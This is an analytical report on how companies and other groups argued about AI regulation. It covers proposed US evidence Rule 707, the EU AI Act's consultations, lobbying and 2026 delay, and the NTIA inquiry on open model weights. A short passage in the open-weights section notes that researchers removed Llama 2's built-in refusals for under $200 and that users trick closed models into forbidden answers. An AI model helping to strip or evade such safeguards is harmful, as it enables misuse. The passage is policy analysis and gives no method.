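In *Gatlin v. Welle* (2025), a man sued the St. Louis police after officers arrested and jailed him largely because of an erroneous face recognition match. The program had searched a database mostly of people of colour with traffic tickets, and the officers had no training in using the program. The court allowed his claim about the lack of training to go ahead. Rule 707 would not have prevented his arrest, because rules of evidence govern what a jury may hear. A strict rule could discourage police from building a case on a match they can't defend at trial, but it can't protect people whose cases end before then.

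### Who commented, and what they wanted

By early November 2025, nearly three months after publication, nobody had commented. The committee then held hearings on 15 and 29 January 2026 and closed the comment period on 16 February. Its May agenda mentions more than 70 written comments. Capra counted 59 that addressed Rule 707. The larger figure probably includes the 15 comments on a separate proposal about criminal convictions.

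Of the 59 comments, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Capra put one more in a category of its own, because it ran to 18 pages and hardly mentioned the rule. (These figures add up to 58.)

Several of the 27 opponents thought that Rule 707 would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporations and the lawyers who defend them, called the text too permissive and proposed a presumption that "machine opinions" are admissible only through an expert. The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, applauded the rule's goals in *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) but argued that the text would probably encourage unreliable evidence. Chris Johnson, a lawyer, wrote that the courts should be "pushing hard against the introduction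 of AI evidence".

Capra called this a common misconception, since the rule would add a requirement where none clearly exists. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who testified at the second hearing, agreed. She wrote that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth and Capra are right about the current law, but the critics reasonably worried that a judge who reads a rule about AI "without an expert witness" might take it as official permission to proceed without one. The warnings against doing so appeared only in the explanatory note, which Lawyers for Civil Justice argued could not control the rule's text.

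Others thought the rule redundant or premature. Jeannine Kenney, a lawyer, argued that nobody would offer machine learning evidence without an expert and that the authenticity rules already allow judges to insist on reliability. *Gogic* gives some support to her second point, though prosecutors in that case did try to proceed without an expert. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to see what problems arise before a rule is written, because it might quickly become outdated.

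According to Furman, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the New York City Bar Association replied that the problem is happening now, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule in a letter of 4 February, arguing that parties should not be able to use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

The small number of reported cases doesn't settle whether the rule is premature. Judges usually write an opinion on evidence only if somebody objects, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know that a program produced a result has no reason to object. But the magistrate judges' concern about timing is serious, because the technology changes faster than federal evidence rules, which take years to amend.

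Most commenters agreed that the term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. Two pointed out that it could cover emails, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) noted that, taken literally, it includes a computer printout. Capra answered that the rule would apply only to output that amounts to an expert opinion, not to ordinary records. Capra's reading is correct, but so many lawyers misread the text that judges might have misread it too.

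### Can validation replace an expert?

The dispute closest to the companies' arguments in other dockets was about whether a jury should ever see AI output without an expert's support. Furman reports that some commenters wanted an expert in every case. Others found this unnecessarily strict, because unbiased validation tests could show that a system is reliable. Some of them thought that AI might one day be "self-validating", presumably by proving its own accuracy, which would make a rule requiring experts out of date.

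The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda book includes long extracts from academic articles on both sides. In *Generative AI as Courtroom Evidence* (2025), Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney argue that good independent testing should be enough even if nobody can explain how a model reaches its results. They borrow a question from the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who ask whether you would rather fly in a new aircraft with a detailed explanation of why it is safe or in one that has completed 100 flights without an explanation. Most people would choose the second. *Daubert* also lists testing and error rates among the factors a judge should consider, so this argument does not require special treatment of AI.

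However, Feigenson and Carney concede that the necessary tests of generative models did not yet appear to exist. Developers test their own products, but outsiders have done little testing of AI used in the justice system, partly because they can't examine proprietary code, and their results are mixed. So in 2025, the claim that an expert requirement would keep out well-validated technology applied mostly to future technology.

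Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito take the opposite view in *Machines Like Me* (2024). They argue that *Daubert* requires a judge to assess the method as well as the result, which is impossible if nobody can trace how a neural network reached its result. They describe a system that learned to tell huskies from wolves by detecting snow, which tended to be in the background of the husky pictures. Such a system could score very well on test pictures from the same collection but fail on a husky photographed in summer.

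This example shows a weakness in validation studies, but researchers could have found the fault with a study that used pictures taken in other places and seasons. The test has to resemble the case at hand, and a judge will often need an expert to say whether it does.

Even an accurate error rate can mislead a jury if nobody explains it. Suppose a good study finds that a face recognition program wrongly matches two different people only once in 10,000 comparisons. Police then compare a suspect's picture with a database of 500,000 photographs. If the real offender isn't in the database, the expected number of false matches is

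500,000 × 1/10,000 = 50.

A juror who hears "one error in 10,000" may think the defendant is almost certainly guilty, even though the program could be expected to match about 50 innocent people. An operator who reads out the study's error rate is unlikely to point this out, but an expert could do so without knowing how the program works internally.

Requiring expert testimony is therefore different from requiring an explanation of the model. Jurs and DeVito's position would exclude evidence from most neural networks even if an expert testified. A judge could instead require an expert to present and defend the test results. That would allow evidence from an opaque but well-tested system and still give the other side someone to question.

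The idea of self-validating AI is weaker. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert had used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot to check his calculation of damages but couldn't remember what he had asked it. The New York court entered the same question into Copilot repeatedly and got a different figure each time. When the court asked whether the calculations were reliable enough for a trial, Copilot answered that experts should always verify them. Later systems may be much more consistent, but a system's report on its own accuracy would still need independent testing, because it comes from the source whose reliability is in dispute.

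Cost is the best practical argument against requiring an expert. Stephen Herman, a lawyer, objected that Rule 707 would impose costs on plaintiffs and so violate the constitutional right to a jury in civil cases. An expert requirement would also apply to a poor defendant who wanted to use a program's output to show innocence. Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a professor, expected the burden to be manageable. They thought judges would order early disclosure of AI evidence and settle challenges before trial, without a full hearing in every case.

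### Who had something to gain

Companies that sell forensic, policing or legal software had little visible role in this debate. Furman's report attributes no argument to such a company, and Capra doesn't identify any of the first 15 commenters in his summary as a vendor. Those 15 are mostly individual lawyers, along with a law firm, the magistrate judges' association, Lawyers for Civil Justice, and Grimm and Grossman. A vendor could still have been among the other 44 commenters or have worked through an association.

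One likely reason is that Rule 707 would bind the people who offer evidence and place no direct duty on the companies that make the software. But it would still affect those companies. One witness in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) asked whether OpenAI would have to hand over its training materials or source code when a party relied on a product that uses ChatGPT. Jessie Randazzo, a lawyer who supported the rule, asked the committee to address what happens when defendants can't examine a proprietary system. A vendor that wants to protect its code has a commercial reason to prefer validation studies to detailed explanations, even if the studies are also the better evidence.

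Those who did comment also had interests. A stricter test for evidence tends to help the members of Lawyers for Civil Justice, because corporations are often defendants in injury suits, where the plaintiff has to prove the case. Accepting Herman's objection about cost would help plaintiffs. These interests don't make either argument wrong.

The Justice Department, which opposed the rule, has a more direct interest because it offers the kind of evidence the rule would restrict. *Gafford* and *Gogic* were both federal prosecutions. The department has considerable experience of how such evidence works at trial, but a lighter rule would also make its cases easier to prove. Both the department and the federal public defenders' service, whose clients would face much of this evidence, have a seat on the advisory committee and the right to comment. Having both on the committee provides a check that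 the FDA's comment process lacks.

### The redraft and the October meeting

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It had revised the text, and the new version would need another round of public comment. The committee chose to consult technology experts before deciding whether to publish that version. It could make this decision without giving the reasoned response to comments that an agency must give when it issues a final rule.

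Furman sets out the redraft, which goes a long way towards the critics who wanted more protection:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" in place of "machine-generated evidence", with a definition from a 2020 statute.
- It writes the four reliability requirements into the rule itself and no longer refers to Rule 702 for them.
- It "ordinarily requires" an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A judge may accept other proof in "exceptional circumstances".
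- It requires reasonable notice to the other side.

The explanatory note is also stricter. Under the August version, with additions from November, a party could make up for an unexplainable system by showing how the system learned and proving a low error rate, for example through validation studies. The redraft adds that the party should do this "through an expert" and that judges should consider whether independent evaluators have access to the system, for instance through research licences. A vendor that refuses such licences could therefore make its software less useful to police and other customers who need to rely on it in court.

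The redraft still leaves room for better technology. "Exceptional circumstances" could include an unusually well-tested system, and the note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies as possible proof. The rule also wouldn't apply where a judge can take judicial notice of a fact because it is beyond reasonable dispute. If a technology became as trustworthy as an ordinary thermometer, a party might not need an expert. The lost-benefit argument is therefore weaker against this redraft than against a rule with no exceptions. It would be stronger if someone could name a validated system that courts would wrongly exclude.

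The redraft still allows an expert to satisfy the judge before trial and then never appear before the jury. Its note acknowledges this problem and suggests that judges warn jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong. Jurors won't learn from a general warning whether a particular program is bad at comparing blurred faces. Lawyers for Civil Justice asked the committee, in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, to discuss whether anyone can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

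By the time the committee met in Boston on 15 October 2026, it was also considering a separate draft rule on deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images that look or sound real. Under this draft, Rule 901(c), a party that challenges an item would first have to produce enough evidence to support a finding that someone fabricated it with generative AI. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake Evidence* (2026) reports that only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure helps explain why the committee was in no hurry to act on deepfakes, but it doesn't measure how often parties offer acknowledged AI output without an expert.

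On the day of the meeting, OpenAI told the judiciary that there may never be a scientific way to detect fakes, even as technology improves, according to 台灣大紀元's *AI影片以假亂真 OpenAI：未來恐難全識破* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper report. Meta also warned about deepfakes, IBTimes UK reports. If OpenAI is right, an honest challenger could struggle to meet the draft's first step, because there might be no test for the recording. The challenger would have to look for other evidence, such as proof that they were somewhere else.

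OpenAI has mixed interests in giving this warning. The warning draws attention to harm that generative AI can cause, which a company selling generative AI would not obviously want to stress. But it also weakens any case for making such companies supply a reliable detector. Independent researchers can test the claim by running detectors on new fakes, so judges needn't rely on the company's word.

The committee may not finish either rule. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project because of concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI.

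## The EU AI Act: from the first consultations to the delay of its rules

The European Union passed one law for most uses of AI while US courts were still deciding whether AI evidence needs its own rule. Companies commented on the AI Act before the European Commission drafted it, lobbied while lawmakers amended it, and asked for delays after it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content, and leaves most other systems alone. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machines or medical devices, or if its purpose is on a list that includes hiring and grading students. Before selling such a system, the provider (roughly, the vendor) must carry out a conformity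 assessment to show that it meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, explains that providers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, have separate duties that depend on the models' capabilities. All of these providers must document their models and have a copyright policy, with some exceptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents.

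### What business asked for in 2020

The Commission's broadest consultation on the Act ran from February to June 2020, about a year before it proposed the law, and received 1,216 contributions. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) covers 505 of them. It excludes those from private citizens, organisations outside the EU and contributors who could not be identified. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the 505, NGOs and consumer groups 109, and academic institutions 85. The rest came from trade unions, public authorities and others.

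The Commission's questionnaire asked respondents to rate statements from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). For each respondent, the researchers averaged the answers to six questions about possible harms, such as danger to safety, discrimination and breaches of fundamental rights. They did the same for six questions about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, good training data, and clear liability and safety rules. Their statistical models gave these average scores:

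| Group | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Other | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than the other groups and wanted laxer rules, but they didn't oppose regulation. Their score of 4.18 lies between "important" and "very important". However, the questions were general, and a company can honestly rate human oversight as very important and still oppose a rule that specifies who must oversee its product and how often.

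Technology companies seemed less worried about AI than other businesses, by about 0.4 points, although this difference was only weakly significant. Both groups wanted about equally strict requirements. Technology companies may have been less worried because they understood the technology better or because they had more to sell, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

The study's comparison between countries has the same problem. As a country's commercial AI sector goes from the weakest to the strongest on the study's index, the predicted concern of its businesses falls from about 4.1 to 3.8, and their support for requirements falls from about 4.4 to 4.1. One would expect this if commercial interest shaped companies' views of risk, but also if companies with more experience of AI found it less dangerous than they had feared.

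Tallberg and colleagues didn't count safety arguments, but they quote from several written submissions. The aerospace company Thales wanted more emphasis on AI's benefits. The Computer & Communications Industry Association's European branch warned that strict liability would have "a chilling effect on innovation" and increase costs. DigitalEurope, which represents the digital industry, wanted to avoid burdensome requirements for companies that sell worldwide. None of these quotations contains a claim that the rules would injure anyone. The study measured only what organisations wanted, not whether they influenced the Commission.

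### OpenAI's 2022 paper to EU officials

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained little about general-purpose systems. By mid-2022, lawmakers were considering amendments that would cover them, and OpenAI began to lobby. Three of its employees met Commission officials in June, and in September it sent a seven-page paper to officials at the Commission and the Council. The paper became public only in June 2023, when Perrigo (2023) published it in TIME, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after a freedom of information request. Until then, critics could not answer it as they could have answered a comment on a public docket. OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for the paper.

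OpenAI made five main requests:

| Request in 2022 | Reason OpenAI gave | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt general-purpose providers from high-risk duties if they forbid high-risk uses, assess misuse and reduce it | The draft would discourage companies from looking for misuse | General-purpose models have separate duties and are not high-risk by default |
| Don't classify generators of realistic text, audio and video as high-risk | Transparency rules could deal with deception | Not on the high-risk list, but providers must mark the output |
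| Don't require a new assessment for changes that improve safety | Assessment would delay safety updates | No such exemption |
| In hiring and education, cover only systems that materially affect people's opportunities | Drafting job descriptions or test questions is low-risk | Exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk |
| Make it quick to add uses to the high-risk list and to remove them | New risks will emerge, and some uses will prove safe | The Commission can do both without a new law |

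OpenAI supported its first request with a good argument about incentives. Under the Council's draft, a provider could avoid the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". OpenAI pointed out that a company could keep its exemption by not investigating misuse. This argument doesn't fit any of the five common forms, and it is unusually easy to check because an official could see the problem by reading the draft, without any data from OpenAI.

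OpenAI's proposed solution also suited the company, which could expect to qualify for the exemption it was drafting. The paper described OpenAI's existing checks at length and called them "industry-leading". Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now summed up the paper for TIME as "trust us to self-regulate". He found this hard to reconcile with the company's public calls for regulation, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, was then repeating to governments around the world. The final Act avoids the bad incentive differently, by requiring providers of the most capable models to look for serious risks whether or not they already suspect misuse.

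Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, compared the paper with the text the European Parliament adopted on 14 June 2023 and told TIME that OpenAI "got what they asked for". That text was a negotiating position, not the final law, but her comment still describes the outcome on classification fairly well.

Showing that OpenAI caused that outcome is much harder. Microsoft and Google had also argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk use rather than on those that build it. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 then made general-purpose AI a major political issue, and lawmakers added duties that none of the 2022 drafts contained. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported a separate category for these models. The result matches its request, but the documents don't show which company, if any, persuaded the lawmakers.

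The exemption for hiring and education is a similar case. Leufer said that after OpenAI raised its concerns, lawmakers added an exemption that "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". The final exemption is broader than the request, since it can apply to any use on the high-risk list, and it doesn't use OpenAI's wording. The official who drafted it may have read OpenAI's paper, but could also have just noticed that the original list covered software for writing job advertisements.

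On generated content, the paper suggested that lawmakers rely on the transparency rules, under which providers might have to watermark content or be able to confirm that their system had produced it. OpenAI was prepared to accept this duty, and proposing it gave lawmakers another way to address the same harm, which is more useful to them than an objection alone. The final Act requires providers to mark generated content in a form that software can detect.

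### Would reassessment slow down safety fixes?

OpenAI argued directly that the draft Act could delay updates to AI systems. The draft required a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification", defined partly as a change that affects whether the system complies with the Act. OpenAI releases products with tight restrictions and then adjusts them as it learns how people use them, and it feared that many of these adjustments would require a new assessment. It gave the example of hate speech, where a company may need to update its system quickly when a new social movement changes what counts as hateful.

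Its proposed exemption would have covered only changes that the provider made for safety and didn't reasonably expect to harm anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights. If the provider later had reason to think a change might do such harm, it would have had to withdraw the change and complete a new assessment before reintroducing it.

The paper gives no estimate of how long an assessment would take, and the delay may be shorter than the paper implies. Perrigo described the process as a potentially lengthy assessment by EU officials, but providers assess most of the systems on the high-risk list themselves. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the main ones that may need an outside assessor. For a hiring tool, the delay would depend largely on how quickly the company could test its change and document the results.

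OpenAI also conceded in a footnote that the rule might not apply to it, since it mainly provided general-purpose systems. It argued that the rule would still slow safety work if OpenAI or its customers built high-risk applications. The concession is an honest limit on the argument, but a reader who skipped the footnote would have thought the danger much greater.

The exemption also had a weakness, because a change made for safety can cause unexpected harm. Suppose a company updates a hiring tool so that it stops favouring younger applicants. The new version ignores dates of birth but gives more weight to unbroken employment, so it ranks mothers lower. A new assessment might reveal this before employers use the update, while the duty to withdraw the change would help only after someone noticed the harm.

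The final Act contains no exemption for safety changes, but it is more lenient on planned changes than the draft that OpenAI criticised. According to the European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of its online guide to the Act, a change is a substantial modification only if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment. Under the Commission's *Article 43*, changes to systems that keep learning after release don't require a new assessment if the provider determined them in advance. The Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the reasoning, adds that the provider must have assessed those changes at the start.

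This is similar to the FDA's predetermined change control plan, and it also doesn't cover weaknesses that nobody foresaw. The rule for learning systems was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal, so it can't have come from OpenAI's paper. Lawmakers later added the wording about foreseen and planned changes to the definition. OpenAI may have had some influence on that addition, but it had instead asked for freedom to make urgent, unplanned changes.

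Of the five requests, lawmakers therefore rejected the one that relied most directly on safety. The requests they largely met were about which systems the strict rules should cover.

What counts as a substantial modification still matters to companies. Daniel Schnurr examined the question in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, published while lawmakers were finishing their first amendments to the Act. He discloses that the series it belongs to received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE says its research has strict academic independence, but companies with an interest in the answer help pay for some of the expert discussion that regulators draw on, and none of this appears in a consultation file.

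### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act states the duties for general-purpose models in broad terms, so the Commission arranged for a code of practice to explain how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds, taking comments from about 1,000 participants and meeting separately with model providers. The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

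OpenAI announced within a day that it intended to sign. In the same statement, it said that Europe had focused too much on regulation and that it was time to help people build things. Anthropic announced on 21 July that it would sign, and argued for the code on safety grounds. It said that the code would promote transparency and accountability about serious risks, and that safety requirements should stay flexible because the methods keep changing. Anthropic already published a framework for managing such risks, so the safety chapter would require less new work from it than from a rival without one. That gives Anthropic a commercial reason to support the code, although its safety argument could still be right.

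Google agreed on 30 July to sign, but said that departures from EU copyright law, steps that could slow approvals, and requirements that might expose trade secrets could harm Europe's competitiveness. The complaint about trade secrets, like the intellectual property objection to HTI-1, concerned commercial harm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in mid-July that the company would probably sign once it had read the documents, and it later signed.

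Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had already said in February 2025 that the company wouldn't sign the draft as it stood. On 18 July he said the final code created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back AI development in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. At least in these announcements, companies didn't claim that the code's safety chapter would make people less safe.

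The safety duties changed during drafting. The second draft, in December 2024, listed large-scale illegal discrimination among the risks that every signatory to the safety chapter would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that companies might consider. Under the final code, signatories must always assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also follow a process for identifying other risks, which can include risks to fundamental rights.

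Providers had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, and a shorter mandatory list was in their interest. But the drafters also had a legal reason to shorten it. The Act defines these large-scale risks as specific to the most capable models, and much simpler software can also discriminate on a large scale. Only the timing and direction of the change suggest that companies influenced it.

The code remains weaker than a formal standard because following it doesn't let a company presume that it meets the corresponding duties, as following an official EU standard would. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament. Signatories continue to present the code and the Act as compatible with their own plans. In its 2026 statement *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening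 its compliance and described supplying its most advanced cybersecurity models to European agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

Companies asked for lighter rules before the Act was final. Tallberg and colleagues note that in June 2023, about 150 executives signed an open letter warning that without lighter rules, Europe would miss its chance to become a technology leader again. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's duties for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause.

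In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties after all. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presented the proposal as part of a wider programme to make the EU more competitive and reduce the regulatory burden. The European Parliament and the Council agreed on a final text in spring 2026. Parliament voted for it on 16 June, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June.

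The resulting law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), justifies the delay mainly on the grounds that technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not ready on time. The standards matter because the Act's requirements are abstract. For instance, a provider must make its system accurate and robust, and a standard can specify which tests to run. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, those bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one in August.

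It is hard to say how much the executives' letter achieved, because the Commission changed its mind after both the letter and the second missed deadline. The letter had also asked for a delay to the general-purpose duties, but lawmakers didn't postpone them. Those duties began to apply in August 2025, and the code of practice for them was ready. If the companies' demands alone had moved the Commission, one might expect it to have delayed both sets of rules. The missing standards explain the difference better, although political pressure may have made the Commission more willing to accept them as a reason for delay.

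The standards aren't entirely independent of companies, because many of the experts on the committees that write them come from industry. That doesn't mean companies held up the work, and the subject is difficult enough to explain a long delay. But a regulator should be cautious about a deadline that depends on documents the regulated companies help to write.

Most of the official reasons for the delay concern cost. The European Union refers to a compliance burden "heavier than expected" and a risk of much higher implementation costs. One could also argue from the same facts that a delay is safer, because without standards each company would choose its own tests, some would choose poor ones, and new authorities might not notice. The regulation comes close to this argument when it mentions the risk of "divergent interpretation and uneven application". But nobody had to show that people would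 be safer with no duties for high-risk systems for 16 months than with unevenly applied ones.

Lawmakers insist that the changes don't reduce the Act's level of protection. This is mostly true of the duties that will eventually apply, but less so of the period before they do. If a faulty screening tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the applicant can still rely on anti-discrimination and data protection law, but the vendor may not have tested the tool as the Act would have required from August 2026.

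### Civil society and the changes it influenced

More than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the whole digital package in November 2025, shortly before the Commission published it. They called it the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history and objected to the rushed process. Their main claim about the AI Act was that people would lose protection in areas such as policing, hiring and public services, where those affected often have difficulty detecting errors.

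The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticised the result from the opposite side, because she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Her objection is compatible with the campaigners' in one respect, since a delay doesn't fix badly designed duties and also postpones the protection that well-designed ones would provide.

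Civil society's influence is easiest to see in a rule about registration. Under the original Act, a provider whose system has a purpose on the high-risk list can decide that the system is exempt because it poses no significant risk, but must still register it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty. Campaigners objected that a company could then exempt itself without anyone outside knowing, as did the EU's data protection authorities in a joint opinion of January 2026. The final regulation keeps the duty but shortens the form, and the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". This reason closely matches the objection, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone, but several groups made the same point, so the outcome can't be attributed to any one of them.

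Industry had similar success with machinery. Manufacturers' associations, including Germany's VDMA, complained that their members would have to satisfy both the AI Act and the EU's machinery rules, and asked for them to be covered mainly by the machinery rules. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery largely out of the Act, on the condition that the Commission writes equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Both the request and the change were specific, so the connection between them is fairly clear.

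Lawmakers handled this duplication argument more carefully than a simple exemption would have. For medical devices and several other products, the Act and the sector's own rules both still apply, but the Commission can now lift a particular requirement of the Act if the product rules already protect people equally well. Someone therefore has to identify the requirement, find its equivalent and compare the two. AdvaMed's comments to the FDA would have been more persuasive if they had included such a comparison. Lawmakers weren't wholly consistent, though. They state in one passage that the Act complements product rules without duplicating them, and in another that the Act and the machinery rules might overlap.

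Some changes rest on a safety argument of their own. Privacy law restricts the use of sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, but a company may need these data to find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use them for this purpose under strict safeguards. The new regulation extends the permission to other AI providers and to organisations that use AI. This loosens privacy protection to strengthen protection against discrimination, and whether people end up safer will depend on how well companies follow the safeguards.

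Lawmakers also added a ban on companies selling AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards against it.

### The law in December 2026

Much of the Act now applies, but most duties for high-risk systems do not:

- The original bans have applied since February 2025.
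- The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.
- The new ban on sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. On the same day, the duty to mark generated content began to apply to systems that were already on sale before August.
- The duties for uses on the high-risk list, such as hiring, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
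- The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay also increases the number of systems that may never have to meet the high-risk duties. If a company has sold at least one unit of a system before the duties begin, it can usually keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Vendors now have an extra 16 months to bring hiring tools to market under this exemption.

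This rule creates a more serious version of the problem that OpenAI described in 2022. Suppose a vendor discovers in 2028 that its older hiring tool is unfair to disabled applicants. The high-risk duties don't apply to the tool as long as the vendor leaves its design alone, but the vendor may have to meet all of them if it redesigns the tool to remove the bias. Small corrections probably wouldn't count as a significant change, and other laws still forbid discrimination. But if the tool needs a major repair, leaving it unrepaired may be the vendor's cheapest option under the Act and also the least safe.

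The Commission had wanted to link the new dates to the standards, so that the duties could start sooner if the standards were ready. Lawmakers chose fixed dates to give companies certainty, and told the Commission to have guidance and other support ready in time. In October 2026, the standards bodies published one standard, on how providers should manage quality. The European Parliament reports that the rest were still under development. If they are late again in 2027, companies could repeat the argument that worked in 2025, but only a new law could move the dates.

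## Open model weights: companies that drew opposite safety conclusions

The EU's AI Act makes some exceptions for open models and doesn't stop companies from publishing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine its answers. In early 2024, the US government asked whether it should stop companies from publishing weights. Meta had published the weights of its Llama 2 models, so anyone could download, run and alter them. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private and sold access to the model. Each company gave the government safety reasons for its own approach.

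The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Department of Commerce, issued the request for comment. An executive order of October 2023 had told the department to consult the public and report to the President. Because the NTIA had not proposed a rule, it did not have to respond to the 332 comments it received. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the resulting report, published that July, is based largely on those comments.

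### Why a release is permanent

Suppose a developer learns that its chatbot gives useful help with writing malware. If people use the chatbot through the developer's servers, the developer can retrain it, add a filter or block the users involved. If the developer has published the weights, it can only offer a corrected version, and the old copies will keep working on computers it can't reach. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass files directly to one another, so no single website could withdraw it.

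Built-in refusals offer limited protection, because anyone with the weights can train them away. The NTIA cites researchers who did this to a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Users also trick closed models into giving forbidden answers, but the provider can see their prompts and take action.

The same access has safety benefits. A researcher who has the weights can examine how the model works inside, retrain it and try out defences, which is hard to do through a website that only returns text. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. But outside scrutiny makes people safer only if somebody fixes the faults that researchers find and users switch to the fixed version.

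### What five companies told the NTIA

The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC* summarises the comments from IBM, Google and Microsoft. The initiative promotes open-source software and chose which comments to feature, but the passages the NTIA quotes from Google and Microsoft are similarly moderate.

| Company | How it earned money from models in 2024 | Its view of safety |
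|---|---|---|
| Meta | Gave Llama away, and used AI in free apps that advertising pays for | Outside scrutiny generally makes open models safer |
| IBM | Sold AI software and consulting to businesses, and owned Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software | Open development increases AI safety |
| OpenAI | Sold subscriptions and access to closed models | Control over access lets a developer stop misuse |
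| Google | Sold access to its closed Gemini models and gave away the smaller Gemma models | Openness is a matter of degree, and its benefits and risks need careful assessment |
| Microsoft | Rented out computing on which customers ran both OpenAI's and Meta's models | Policy should address the specific risks that open weights add |

Meta (2024) wrote that openness leads to "better, safer products" because many more people look for faults. Developers had reported dozens of bugs and possible improvements in Llama 2, and Meta had used these reports in its next models. The reports show that people were looking for faults, but Meta didn't say how many of the faults affected safety. Meta conceded that problems in open models can be harder to fix because the developer can't patch every copy.

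Meta also argued that closed models may not stay closed, because thieves and careless employees can release the weights. An earlier Llama model had leaked in 2023. This is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but it doesn't show that publication is safer, since a theft might never happen and publication gives everyone the weights at once. Meta answered that after a theft, only the developer would know enough about the model to limit the damage.

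Meta also argued that if the US restricted its own open models, other countries would fill the "vacuum", possibly with models that didn't reflect American values. But Meta did not want every model to be open. It had withheld the weights of Audiobox, a model that generates speech, because people might use it to impersonate others. It also said that release decisions should take account of "business needs", and that publishing a model might make no commercial sense once training cost more than $1 billion.

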